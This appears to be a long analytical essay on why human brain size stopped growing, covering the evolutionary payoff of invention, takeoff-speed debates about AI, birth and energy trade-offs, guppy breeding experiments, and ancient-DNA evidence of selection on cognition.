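Evolutionary incapacity is a poor explanation for brain size. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the brain grew so quickly in our lineage that fairly simple genetic mechanisms must control its size. They also warn that an inability explains nothing if evolution could have reached the same result by another route. Evolution could have added more neurons, so we still need to know why it stopped. Incapacity better explains why brains lack things like the speed of a transistor, which no number of neurons can provide.

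Value discordance matters most for this position. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish traits that are good for the person who has them from traits that are good for society, and they put inventiveness and useful economic productivity in the second group. Their detailed example is compassion. An unusually compassionate forager might have been good for the whole band, but would have been worse at threatening enemies and more likely to spare some who later came back. Selection could therefore have worked against compassion. They don't work through inventiveness, but the same reasoning applies.

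### Who benefits from a better trap

A forager who thinks of a better fish trap can't easily keep it secret, because anyone who sees it can build one. Suppose this happens in a band of 100 people, and the extra fish let five more children survive. If everyone benefits equally, each person gains 0.05 of a child. But the inventor had 0.4 fewer children because of the time and food used on designs that failed.

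The inventor's family, ten people including the inventor, gets a tenth of the benefit, or half a child. Inventing seems to have just paid off. But relatives share only some of the inventor's genes. If each of the other nine has an even chance of having inherited the same variant for inventiveness, the gain to the variant is:

0.05 + (9 × 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.275

This is less than the 0.4 that the inventor lost, so selection works against the variant, even though the band as a whole gained 4.6 children. Only 5.5% of the total benefit goes to copies of the variant in the family. The total benefit to the band would have to be more than 18 times the inventor's loss before selection favoured the tendency to invent.

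If every other band also copies the trap, the variant does even worse. Everyone has the same number of extra children, so nobody's genes become more common, and the inventor has still spent effort on the failed designs.

The gap between the two returns also grows with the number of people who can copy an idea. In a connected population of 10,000, the same trap would benefit a hundred times as many people, but the inventor's family would still have ten members. In the interview with Patel, Shulman cited research suggesting that technology advanced faster on continents with larger connected populations. Tasmania's small, isolated population lost some of its fishing techniques. An equally clever person could therefore have added far more to technology in a large society than in a small one without having more children.

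People who study culture have long worried about this problem. *From information free riding to information sharing* (2025) describes it as a cooperative dilemma central to cumulative culture, the knowledge that people pass on and add to over generations. Somebody has to produce new knowledge, but researchers assume that copying takes less effort, so each person would do better to leave the inventing to others.

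Since people do invent things, something must make inventing worthwhile. In *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable*, de Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues (2021) modelled the possibility that people compete for prestige and reward originality. In their model, this can keep some people looking for information themselves if they succeed often enough. Prestige that brought the inventor of the fish trap another 0.2 of a child would turn the variant's loss of 0.125 into a gain of 0.075. Parents who teach a skill only to their own children also keep more of its benefit in the family. When there is little knowledge to copy, as in some simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, those who learn for themselves do better than those who copy.

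Much of what a clever forager does benefits that forager directly, without any invention. Examples are remembering where the ripe fruit is and noticing that a rival is lying. The leak affects only the benefits of intelligence that others can copy. We don't know how large a share those were in the Pleistocene, so we can't apply the factor of 18 to the fitness return on cognition as a whole.

Modern inventors have patents and trade secrets, yet they keep little of the value they create. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, compared profit margins with productivity growth in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators keep much of the benefit, margins should be noticeably wider when productivity grows faster. Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture about 7% of an innovation's value in the first year. He assumed, partly from data on patent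 renewals, that imitation and competition reduce this share by about 20% a year. Innovators then keep about 2.2% of the value over the innovation's whole life, and his other estimates run from 1.3% to 3.3%. Most of the rest goes to consumers as lower prices.

The 2.2% is not directly comparable with the 5.5% in the fish-trap example, because Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on an investment, while the 5.5% is what the variant gains before subtracting the inventor's losses. By Nordhaus's measure, a company that recovers its research spending plus an ordinary profit has kept nothing. The 2.2% is also an average, and the share varies widely between inventions. Drug companies seem to keep a substantial share of the value of new drugs, while better weather forecasts benefit everyone for free. Still, the estimate shows that an inventor's reward can be a very poor guide to what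 an invention is worth.

Reproductive payoff can also exaggerate what intelligence does for a group. Bostrom and colleagues use the example of peacocks, which grow huge tails because peahens prefer them. The species would probably do better if every male had a smaller tail, but a male that grew one alone would father fewer chicks. If people used much of their intelligence to outwit one another or to impress mates, some of its reproductive payoff was a loss to others and added nothing to what the group could do. So fitness could be the wrong measure without the technological return being larger. An argument that it was larger needs a separate reason, such as the ease of copying inventions.

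### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to AI in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He was answering a common argument for fast takeoff, which holds that because humans became vastly more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years of the two lineages separating, AI might make a similar leap. Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, quotes Christiano's reply at length and calls it the "changing selection pressures argument".

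Christiano first argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, do science or accumulate culture. These skills overlap only a little with what a chimpanzee needs to do. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at them, but selection would have favoured those changes only weakly. Once our ancestors' circumstances made such skills useful, selection could improve them quickly.

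He gives two reasons why selection didn't favor skills that eventually let humans take over the world. Natural selection can't favor a trait because it will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who, in his words, "barely benefit at all from passing knowledge on", which is the same problem as the fish trap.

Christiano argues that a trait under steady selection tends to change gradually, while a trait not under selection can change abruptly as a side effect. Developers try to make AI useful from the start, so he expects its usefulness to improve fairly smoothly, without a leap like the one from chimpanzee to human. Smooth progress can still be fast, and Ngo points out that even Christiano's scenario is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

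A commenter named Rohin gave an analogy in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A physics student who has never studied abstract algebra takes it up to understand relativity, and learns it unusually quickly because of all the mathematics in physics. A graph of the student's ability in algebra would show a sudden jump, but a graph of their ability in physics would not. The jump reflects what the student was trying to learn and doesn't show that people inherently learn algebra in sudden leaps.

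If Christiano is right, both sides of the takeoff debate lose some evidence. The modest reproductive payoff of intelligence is no longer a good reason to expect modest gains from better AI. The rise of humans also stops being a good reason to expect a sudden leap, because that rise came from a change in what selection rewarded.

Ngo was not fully convinced. He gave rough odds on which of three explanations mattered most in why other animals lack advanced culture. He put 45% on Christiano's explanation, that selection did not directly favour the necessary skills, and 15% on the skills being too complex for animals with less general ability. He put the other 40% on culture not being very useful until an animal is already close to human in other ways.

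To support that last possibility, Ngo cites Lewis and Laland's simulations of how the usefulness of culture depends on accurate copying. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts about ten attempts before somebody gets it wrong, and at 95% it lasts about twenty. A small improvement in copying can thus make culture much more valuable. If so, the human leap came partly from how culture works, and a similar leap could happen in AI even if developers always aim at usefulness. A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow gradually.

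Ngo also doubts that culture could have been useful for long without selection favoring it. Animals have evolved to help one another, often starting with relatives, despite the risk of being exploited, and language might have begun the same way.

Developers also don't always optimize for what they want. Usefulness is hard to measure, so they may train AI on tasks that are easy to score and hope that the resulting abilities carry over to other work. Ngo's example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI trained it to predict text, and its other abilities came as side effects. Christiano expects this kind of ability to change abruptly.

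### How closely the two payoffs are linked

The main objection to this position is that foragers needed general ability too. Tracking an animal means reasoning from faint evidence. Alliances depend on predicting what other people will do, and teaching depends on working out what a learner has misunderstood. With little or no further genetic change, people could later design nuclear reactors. If the same ability serves both forager life and engineering, selection was improving people's capacity for technology all along, even when they had only simple tools such as stone ones.

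This objection is a serious problem for Christiano's claim that selection largely ignored the skills behind science. It is less of a problem for the argument about inventors, because the same ability can have very different payoffs. An extra standard deviation of ability might bring a forager 1% more children and a modern research team 50% more discoveries, even if both use it to reason in the same way.

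Even if fitness is the wrong measure, evidence about how much thinking ability extra brain tissue adds is still relevant. If human brains stopped growing because extra tissue added little ability, that tissue would have added little to science as well. Only the link between ability and number of children depends on what natural selection rewards.

Animal breeders have a way of measuring how far selection for one trait improves another. The genetic correlation between two traits is the degree to which the same genetic variants affect both. If the traits are equally heritable, equally strong selection on the first improves the second at a rate of:

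genetic correlation × the rate under direct selection

With a genetic correlation of 0.8 between success in forager life and ability at technology, natural selection would have improved technological ability almost as fast as a breeder selecting for it directly. With a correlation of 0.1, it would have improved that ability only a tenth as fast, and a lot of easy improvement could be left.

In the comments on his essay, Ngo imagined someone breeding monkeys by always choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilization. Rohin expected their progress to be much smoother than that of our ancestors, as Christiano's argument implies. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a leap similar to the one our ancestors made. Running this experiment would take far too long, but a shorter one could breed one group of animals for solving new problems and another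 for success at finding food in competition with others. If both groups improved about equally at solving new problems, the two abilities would be closely linked.

To measure how the two payoffs are linked, researchers would ideally follow many separate forager camps and record how many more children survive when one member is a standard deviation more able than usual. They would count that person's children separately from everyone else's. Reproductive payoff would be a fair measure of what intelligence did for the camp if nearly all the extra survivors were the able person's own, but it would miss most of the benefit if most were other people's. Researchers would also need to compare the two payoffs at different levels of ability, because the number of children could level off while inventions kept increasing. The closest available data for that comparison are the earnings and patents of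 people in modern economies.

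## How hard the limits were

If the pelvis or the food supply set an absolute limit on brain size, brains could not have grown past it, however useful a larger brain would have been. If they only made a larger brain more dangerous to deliver or harder to feed, its size depended on how useful the extra tissue was. The argument that the extra tissue must have been only modestly useful, because the limit lasted, works only in the second case.

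If brains could not grow past a fixed maximum size, separate populations should have brains bunched just below that maximum, and those brains should stay the same size when food or ways of life change. Breeding animals for larger brains should fail. If brains could grow larger but only with trade-offs, brain size should differ between conditions and change when the conditions change. Breeding for larger brains should then succeed, but the animals should be worse off in some other way.

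### The pace of growth

DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, plotted the brain volumes of 981 apes and hominins from the last ten million years. They fitted a line with bends and estimated the positions of the bends from the data. The line rises slowly until 2.1 million years ago, steeply until 1.5 million years ago and less steeply after that. It drops sharply in the last 3,000 years, though other researchers dispute this drop.

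The formula used earlier for changes in average ability also shows how strong selection must have been to produce this growth. It is called the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

R is the change in average brain size per generation, h² is the heritability, and S is the strength of selection. Brain size is measured in standard deviations (SD), so S is the proportional gain in fitness from a brain one SD larger.

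One SD of brain size is about 10%, so a tripling is about 11 SD. Over four million years, or some 160,000 generations of 25 years, that is 0.00007 SD per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, the selection differential (S) is 0.00014 SD, so people with brains one SD above average needed only 0.014% more children than average, or about one extra child for every 7,000. Twin studies put the heritability of brain volume nearer 0.9, which makes the required advantage even smaller.

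The same calculation gives the selection needed in each period on the bent line:

| Period | Change in brain size | Net fitness advantage needed per SD of larger brain |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.1 million years ago | +7% per million years | 0.003% |
| 2.1 to 1.5 million years ago | +124% per million years | 0.04% |
| 1.5 million to 3,000 years ago | +55% per million years | 0.02% |
| Last 3,000 years (disputed) | −11% in all | −2% |

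These advantages are tiny. The median strength of selection in studies of animal traits, 15% per SD, is about a thousand times the average strength needed for the tripling. In a breeding population of 10,000, chance alone would typically have moved the population average by about 3 SD, up or down, over the same number of generations. The rise of 11 SD is too large to be luck, but weak selection was enough to produce it.

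The averages may hide bursts of strong selection and long reversals. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with bigger brains bringing a large, steady advantage until growth reached a hard limit. If each additional standard deviation of brain size had brought a net 1% more children throughout, brains would have tripled in about 55,000 years. They took about seventy times as long, so something was already slowing growth at 500 millilitres, and again at 900. A hard limit at 1,500 millilitres can't explain that, but drawbacks can if they increased with brain size and if better food, tools and cooperation only gradually made each increase worthwhile. The successive improvements in the brain's algorithms that Yudkowsky describes could have had the same effect by making extra tissue more useful.

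### A limit that hominins got past

At least one apparent limit on brain size turned out to be a trade-off with how fast a species reproduces. Among primates, species with large brains for their bodies tend to have longer pregnancies, nurse for longer and mature later, so they have fewer young. Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik calculated that hominins living like great apes would have reproduced too slowly to replace those who died if their brains had been larger than about 600–700 millilitres. *Homo habilis* and early *Homo erectus* had brains of about that size.

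*The Homo erectus Female Revisited* (Aiello, 2025) describes how their descendants could have got past this limit. A chimpanzee mother nurses each baby for four years and gives birth about every five and a half years, while in the human pattern a mother nurses for about two years and gives birth every three.

Aiello estimated how much energy a *Homo erectus* mother used between one birth and the next, including her own upkeep. She would have used about two-thirds more on a chimpanzee's reproductive schedule than on a human one. On the human schedule, she would have used 15% less energy per child than a much smaller australopith on the chimpanzee schedule, and she could have had more children.

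But she needed more food each day. Pregnancy and nursing together took about 300 kilocalories a day, averaged over the interval between births, compared with about 150 for the australopith. She also had to wean her children before they could find their own food. This could work only if fathers, grandmothers or older children helped feed the family. Hunting and gathering made this easier, because people who hunt and gather together get more calories per hour than foraging apes.

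Aiello considers the period from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago pivotal for these changes, and it is also when brain size increased fastest on DeSilva and colleagues' line. The timing suggests a link, but the order of events is unclear. Teeth show that early *Homo* still grew up at an ape's pace, so a fully human timetable may have come much later. Getting past a limit at 700 millilitres shows that a change in way of life can remove a limit that looked absolute, but it doesn't prove that hominins could have got past one at 1,500.

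### Neanderthals and other contemporaries

Later fossils give some support to the idea of a hard limit. Tattersall and colleagues conclude that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*, and two of these, Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*, reached nearly the same size. The Pleistocene *Homo sapiens* average of 1,499 millilitres falls between the averages for all Neanderthals (1,415) and for ten "classic" and late eastern ones (1,567). The largest skulls are also similar, at 1,740 millilitres for a Neanderthal and 1,775 for *Homo sapiens*. One explanation is that both lineages reached the same limit.

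Similar trade-offs would also explain why Neanderthals and modern humans reached similar brain sizes. Both had large bodies and lived by hunting and gathering, so a larger brain probably brought them similar benefits and drawbacks. Other hominins alive at about the same time had much smaller brains. In Java, the average brain volume of *Homo erectus* rose from 917 millilitres more than a million years ago to 1,148 at Ngandong about 110,000 years ago. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, had a brain of around 500 millilitres. *Homo naledi* is a weaker comparison because its body was small, but the people of Ngandong were well below any maximum that Neanderthals had reached. These differences are what we would expect if the trade-offs varied from place to place, unless the smaller brains were still evolving to be larger.

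Researchers disagree about whether growth slowed as brains approached their largest size, which might also help show how hard the limits were. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* describes faster growth within later species, with the fastest among Neanderthals. It covers 285 skulls and allows for body size and for uncertainty about how the species were related. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, also found that growth accelerated. The bent line, by contrast, rises more slowly after 1.5 million years ago. Tattersall and colleagues think that most increases came with the arrival of new species, and point out that East African brains may have stayed the same size for some 800,000 years.

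If the growth in brain size really was accelerating until it stopped, that is evidence for a hard limit, because drawbacks that increased steadily with brain size should have slowed growth first. But growth could also speed up and then stop if larger brains became increasingly useful for a time and then stopped becoming more useful, as might happen when culture changes what people need to think about.

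### The disputed decline since the ice ages

The last 10,000 years allow a better test because ways of life have changed enormously in that time. If brain size responds to the benefits and drawbacks of a larger brain, it should have changed too.

Hawks (2011), in *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution*, argues that it did. The most detailed evidence comes from Europe, where researchers have estimated brain volumes from the outside measurements of skulls, with an allowance for the thickness of the bone. The averages for men are:

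| Period in Europe | Average volume, men |
|---|---|
| Mesolithic, the last hunter-gatherers (35 skulls) | 1,567 ml |
| Neolithic and Copper Age (1,017 skulls) | 1,496 ml |
| Bronze and Iron Ages | 1,468 ml |
| Roman period | 1,452 ml |
| Early Middle Ages | 1,449 ml |
| Late Middle Ages | 1,418 ml |
| Modern times | 1,391 ml |

Men's brains in northern China also shrank, from 1,510 to 1,400 millilitres over about 6,000 years. In Australia they shrank from 1,405 millilitres near the end of the ice age to 1,272 in recent times. Southern Africa shows a similar decline, but the older sample has only 12 skulls. Nubian skulls dating from about 3,400 to 600 years ago show no clear trend.

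Smaller bodies explain little of this shrinkage. Hawks used the link between body weight and brain size in living people to calculate that a population should lose about 4.3 millilitres of brain for each kilogram of body weight it loses. People have lost less than 5 kilograms on average, which explains about 22 of the missing 100 to 150 millilitres. Height doesn't explain the shrinkage in Europe either, because it stayed about the same for thousands of years while brains shrank by 100 millilitres. Hawks also rules out chance, because populations were large and growing.

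Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, dispute that brain size dropped suddenly 3,000 years ago. Of the 987 skulls they found in the 2021 dataset, 578 belong to the last 100 years. Only 23 date from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, and they come from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. Villmoare and Grabowski kept only *Homo sapiens*, replaced the skulls from each century with their average and reran the analysis. They found no significant change of trend and concluded that human brain size has been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years.

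DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023), in *Human brains have shrunk*, replied that this method gives one odd skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They listed 19 studies since 1934 that report a decline, averaging 8.5%. Some of those studies reuse the same skulls, so they are not fully independent.

The critics seem right about the date. The skulls are too few and too scattered to show that brains began to shrink 3,000 years ago, and the European averages began to fall gradually much earlier. But Villmoare and Grabowski didn't reanalyse the thousands of European skulls that provide the best evidence of a decline. Brains probably did shrink by 5–10% in several parts of the world, though perhaps not everywhere.

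A decline of that size would not have required strong selection. A loss of 130 millilitres is about 0.9 SD. For that loss to occur over 400 generations, people with brains one SD smaller would have needed to have only about 0.45% more children.

A fixed limit wouldn't make brains shrink, so the decline makes more sense if large brains became harder to sustain or less useful. Early farmers ate little protein and often went short of food, which would have made a large brain harder to feed. DeSilva and colleagues suggest that people could rely more on what others knew. Tattersall and colleagues think that language and other symbols allowed people to think better with less brain tissue. Diet can't fully explain the decline, because brains also shrank in Australia, where people kept hunting and gathering.

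Someone who thinks there was a hard limit could answer that the limit tightened. As Mitteroecker and colleagues note, women who grow up in poor countries tend to be short and have narrow pelvises, and farming might have had the same effect on women in the past. Steady heights in Europe count against this, at least for the last 4,000 years. If Villmoare and Grabowski are right that brains didn't shrink at all, a hard limit becomes more plausible, because brain size stayed the same while almost everything else about human life changed.

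### A wall for one birth, a price for a population

In any one birth the pelvis sets a hard limit, since the baby either fits or doesn't. Mitteroecker and colleagues' cliff-edge model shows how this becomes a tradeoff across a population. In the model, fitness rises as the fit tightens, then drops to zero once the baby no longer fits, so a tighter average fit raises the fitness of babies that fit but increases the number that don't. In their main example, each standard deviation of tighter fit raises fitness by a tenth of its maximum, which a baby reaches when it only just fits.

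Selection can shift only the average fit. Using the model's formula, one can work out what happens at different averages:

| Average fit, in SD short of the edge | Births in which the baby doesn't fit | Average fitness (a baby that just fits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 0.70 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 0.74 |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 0.776 |
| 1.7 | 4.5% | 0.784 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.780 |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 0.73 |

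The best average is 1.7 SD short of the edge. Moving it a tenth of an SD closer makes another 1% of births fail, which almost exactly cancels the gain to the rest. Heads could always get a little larger, but each increase would kill more mothers and babies than the last. Populations anywhere between 1.5 and 2.0 SD short of the edge have fitness within 1% of the maximum, although almost three times as many births fail at 1.5 SD as at 2.0 SD.

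Hospital data support the sharp drop. The risk of an emergency Caesarean or an injury to the mother changes little with the size of the baby's head, except among the largest 5–10% of heads, where it climbs steeply. In African studies, the baby is too big for the mother's pelvis in 1.4% to 8.5% of births. In the United States, the figure is 2.3% for babies of 3 to 4 kilograms and 5.8% for heavier ones.

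Making babies match their mothers more closely would reduce failed births without giving up the benefits of a tight fit. Human biology already does some of this. Taller women have larger babies, even when the baby grew from another woman's donated egg. The match can't be perfect, partly because half of the genes that affect the baby's size come from the father.

A wider pelvis would also help, and it is puzzling that one has not evolved, because pelvic dimensions have heritabilities of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, so selection could have widened the birth canal. The traditional explanation, that narrow hips help with upright walking, looks weak. Mitteroecker and colleagues think the mechanical advantage of narrow hips is probably small, and Nelson (2016), in *The Obstetrical Dilemma*, argues there is no evidence that efficient walking requires them. People with wider hips may be able to make up for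 any lost efficiency by moving slightly differently.

The pelvic floor is a better candidate. In four-legged mammals its muscles are upright and mostly move the tail. In humans they form a horizontal sheet that holds up the organs of the belly and, during pregnancy, helps support the baby. Women with wider pelvic openings are more likely to suffer prolapse, in which the organs sag out of place. In 2021 a team that included Mitteroecker simulated the pelvic floor on a computer and found that it sagged disproportionately more as the opening widened. Making the floor thicker helped only partly and made it harder to stretch during birth.

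So a wider pelvis does seem to have a disadvantage, though it has little to do with walking. Nobody has measured how much it reduces the number of surviving children. The effect may be small, since prolapse is rarely fatal. A small effect would still fit the cliff-edge model, in which even a weak benefit from a tighter fit can explain the failed births. If the effect was small, the pelvis can't have blocked a large net benefit from bigger heads.

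The pelvis may not limit the size of a newborn's head. Nelson describes a rival explanation by the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth, in which birth comes when the baby starts to need more energy than its mother can supply. Human pregnancies are slightly longer than expected for a primate of our size, so human babies aren't born especially early. If Dunsworth is right, wider hips would do little to enlarge newborn brains. Adult brains could still have become larger, because about two-thirds of the brain's growth happens after birth.

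### Guppies bred for larger brains

Breeding experiments can test directly for a hard limit on brain size. Researchers in Sweden used descendants of wild guppies from a river in Trinidad to set up three stocks, each from 75 breeding pairs. They bred one line from each stock for large brains relative to body length and another for small ones. The large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% after two generations. By the fifth, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning*, the difference was 15.4%, and the larger brains had 11.9% more neurons.

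The gap in brain size between the two guppy lines widened by 4.5 percentage points per generation at first. If each line contributed half of that, the large-brained fish gained a little over 2% per generation. Hominin brains grew by about 0.002% per generation even in their fastest period, a thousandth of that pace. The gap between the guppy lines later widened by about two points per generation, perhaps because selection had begun to use up the most helpful variants. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* attributes the rapid response to genetic variation that the original population already carried.

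Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) report in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that large-brained females did better on a learning task. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the result showed better learning, and Kotrschal and colleagues defended it. The researchers later tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the correct choice kept switching, and brain size made no difference to how they learned.

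*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* describes a test that comes closer to measuring fitness in the wild. Among fish living with a predator, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones, but large-brained males had no such advantage.

The large-brained guppies also had smaller guts and fewer young, and the females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. They didn't make up for their smaller guts by digesting food more efficiently. The researchers fed them six days a week, so the losses may be greater when food is scarce.

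Wild guppies evidently had the genes for larger brains and could have evolved them within a few generations. That they hadn't suggests that the benefits roughly balanced the losses, as we would expect if a tradeoff limited brain size. Guppies are a good comparison with humans for the food a larger brain needs, but a poor one for birth, because their babies, though born live, don't have to pass through a bony pelvis.

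### More neurons in the same space

A brain can also gain neurons without getting bigger. In 2016 a team led by Seweryn Olkowicz counted the neurons of 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, have about twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass. A macaw's brain weighs about 20 grams and has some 3 billion neurons, about two and a half times as many per gram as a human brain.

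Denser brains would have let hominins add neurons without larger heads or harder births. The extra neurons would still have required more food, though perhaps not in proportion to their number, since pigeon neurons use only about a third as much glucose as those of mammals. Yet human neurons are no more densely packed than expected for a primate brain of our size.

If the pelvis was the only thing keeping our ancestors from a large gain in fitness, even slightly smaller neurons should have spread quickly, because more of them would fit in the same skull. Perhaps they didn't because extra neurons added little fitness. Or perhaps mammals can't reach a bird's design by small steps, because the two lineages have evolved separately for more than 300 million years and build their brains differently. In that case the size of mammal neurons is close to a hard limit, and we can infer little from its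 persistence about how much extra neurons would have helped.

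## Ancient DNA evidence of selection on cognitive ability

DNA from ancient skeletons can provide indirect evidence of whether human brains became better at thinking without changing size, which skulls can't show. If selection was still raising cognitive ability after the ice ages, genetic variants that improve it should have become more common over the following millennia.

*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, Nature, April 2026) is the largest search for such changes. It analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and found that variants associated today with higher intelligence test scores became more common, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. The interpretation of this result depends on how much we can infer from a polygenic score about people who lived so long ago.

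### What a polygenic score measures

Researchers build a polygenic score from data on living people. In a genome-wide association study, they compare up to hundreds of thousands of volunteers at millions of places in the genome, and estimate how much each variant is associated with a trait such as test results. They then add up the associations:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

Here g is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and w is the average difference in the trait per copy. The same sum can be calculated for a skeleton if enough of its DNA survives.

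A polygenic score for intelligence accounts for little of the variation between people, because each variant has a tiny effect that is hard to measure, and because upbringing and chance also matter. *Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies* describes a score, drawn from a study of 269,867 people, that explains about 5.2% of the variation in intelligence. The correlation between score and intelligence is the square root of that, or 0.23. People who score one SD above the mean are therefore, on average, only about 0.23 SD, or 3.4 IQ points, above the mean in intelligence.

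A rise of one SD in the score moves the median person up to about the 85th percentile of scores, but it predicts a move to only about the 59th percentile in ability. The two are easy to confuse. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Reich*, the 2026 interview with one of the study's leaders, Patel took a rise of one SD to mean that the median person had moved up to the 85th percentile.

Scores are also less reliable for people unlike the volunteers. Most variants in a score only sit near a variant that affects the trait, and people usually inherit the two together. Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, points out that these pairings differ between populations, including past ones, so a score that works in modern Britain may mean little for people in the Stone Age.

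Scores can be misleading and are a poor way to compare the abilities of such distant populations, as two results show. Reich told Patel that the hunter-gatherers of Europe score three SD below the modern average. Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, got almost the same figure for eight Neanderthals and two Denisovans, extinct groups whose ancestors separated from ours some 600,000 years ago. The two teams used different scores, but taken at face value, their results would put the European hunter-gatherers, who were members of our own species, level with Neanderthals.

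### A trend that migration doesn't explain

Akbari and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by looking for change within populations. Migration can shift the average score substantially even without selection. About 4,500 years ago, for example, herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian seas moved into Europe and eventually contributed 40–80% of the DNA there.

The researchers therefore predict each person's score from how closely that person is related to everyone else in the data. They then test whether the date when the person lived improves the prediction:

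score = constant + γ × date + ancestry + chance

The number γ is the change in the score over 10,000 years, in standard deviations of the score among living people. Reich compares the data to an archipelago of small populations, each fairly isolated for a few centuries between migrations. If selection was acting, scores should have moved in the same direction in Britain, Hungary and Italy.

The table gives γ for several traits. The last column divides it by 345, the number of 29-year generations in 10,000 years.

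| Trait that the score predicts today | Change in the score over 10,000 years (± standard error) | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | +1.12 ± 0.12 SD | +0.0032 SD |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 ± 0.12 SD | +0.0021 SD |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 ± 0.13 SD | +0.0018 SD |
| Light skin | +1.80 ± 0.10 SD | +0.0052 SD |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 ± 0.12 SD | −0.0021 SD |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 ± 0.13 SD | −0.0030 SD |

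With a correlation of 0.23 between the intelligence score and ability, the 0.74 SD rise in the score predicts a 0.17 SD rise in ability. This is about 2.5 IQ points, or one point every 4,000 years.

Two other tests gave significant results for every trait in the table. One uses only the direction of each variant's effect, not its size. The other checks whether variants with larger effects also show stronger selection. The trends in income, intelligence and schooling depended on many genes. Akbari and colleagues had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome before these signals disappeared.

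Reich said that when the researchers repeated the analysis in 2,000-year windows, the intelligence score rose fastest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, at a rate equivalent to two SD per 10,000 years. At that rate, the score would have risen by about 0.4 SD over the period, roughly half of the total increase. The researchers found no sign of selection on the score in the past 2,000 years, although Reich had expected any selection to be strongest then.

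### Signals that turned out to be false

Geneticists have good reason to be suspicious of such trends, because they can result from a problem called population stratification. Suppose that people in the north of a country are taller because they drink more milk, and that a harmless variant happens to be more common there. An association study may then wrongly count the variant as one that increases height. If migrants from the north later spread the variant, the average height score will rise without any selection. Gusev, in *The Infinitesimal*, blames stratification for "a decade of sensationally false genetic findings".

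Differences in ancestry can be mistaken for selection, as has happened with height. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, which covers more than 1,600 ancient genomes, links the height difference between northern and southern Europe to steppe ancestry rather than selection. When Akbari and colleagues looked for a trend in the height score without correcting for ancestry, they found one with odds against chance of more than 10^150 to one. It vanished after the correction. They also retested 38 places in the genome where earlier scans had reported selection. Twenty failed, mostly because the earlier scans had not fully corrected for ancestry.

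The correction could still be imperfect, so the researchers ran two further checks, mainly on years of schooling, for which the association studies are largest. In one, they replaced the European weights with weights measured in East Asia. Any stratification that distorts the East Asian weights should be unrelated to migration within ancient Europe. The schooling score still rose, and of the 31 traits examined, schooling was the only one to pass all three tests after correction for the number of traits.

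The second check used weights from family studies. Each parent passes on a random half of their variants, so comparing the variants a child did and didn't inherit removes the effects of ancestry and family background. With these weights, the three tests gave p-values of 0.027, 0.015 and 0.029. Each is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but well above the 0.0015 needed after correction for the 34 traits examined. The tests also overlap heavily, so they aren't three separate confirmations. The results give modest support, and they come from family studies much smaller than the ordinary ones.

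Together, these checks make it unlikely that the rise in the schooling score is purely an artefact. The evidence for the intelligence score is weaker because it relies more on the ancestry correction and on the close genetic link between intelligence and schooling.

### Where other studies agree and disagree

Earlier work gave mixed results. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* (2022) reports that cognitive scores stagnated or fell slightly between the early Upper Palaeolithic, tens of thousands of years ago, and the arrival of farming. *Evolutionary Trends of Polygenic Scores in European Populations* (Piffer and Kirkegaard, 2024) reports that scores for intelligence and schooling rose over the past 12,000 years. Piffer later found a similar rise in 1,245 ancient genomes from eastern Eurasia, but changes in ancestry partly explained the trends,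 so they are weak evidence of selection.

Barton, Rohland and colleagues applied the newer method to 1,862 people from eastern Eurasia in *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*. Selection there resembled selection in the west across many traits, perhaps because both populations took up farming. The similarity is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't guarantee that cognitive scores rose in both places.

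*Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* reports no trend over 15,000 years in variants linked to dyslexia. It tested only 104 variants, so it could easily have missed small changes spread across hundreds of places in the genome.

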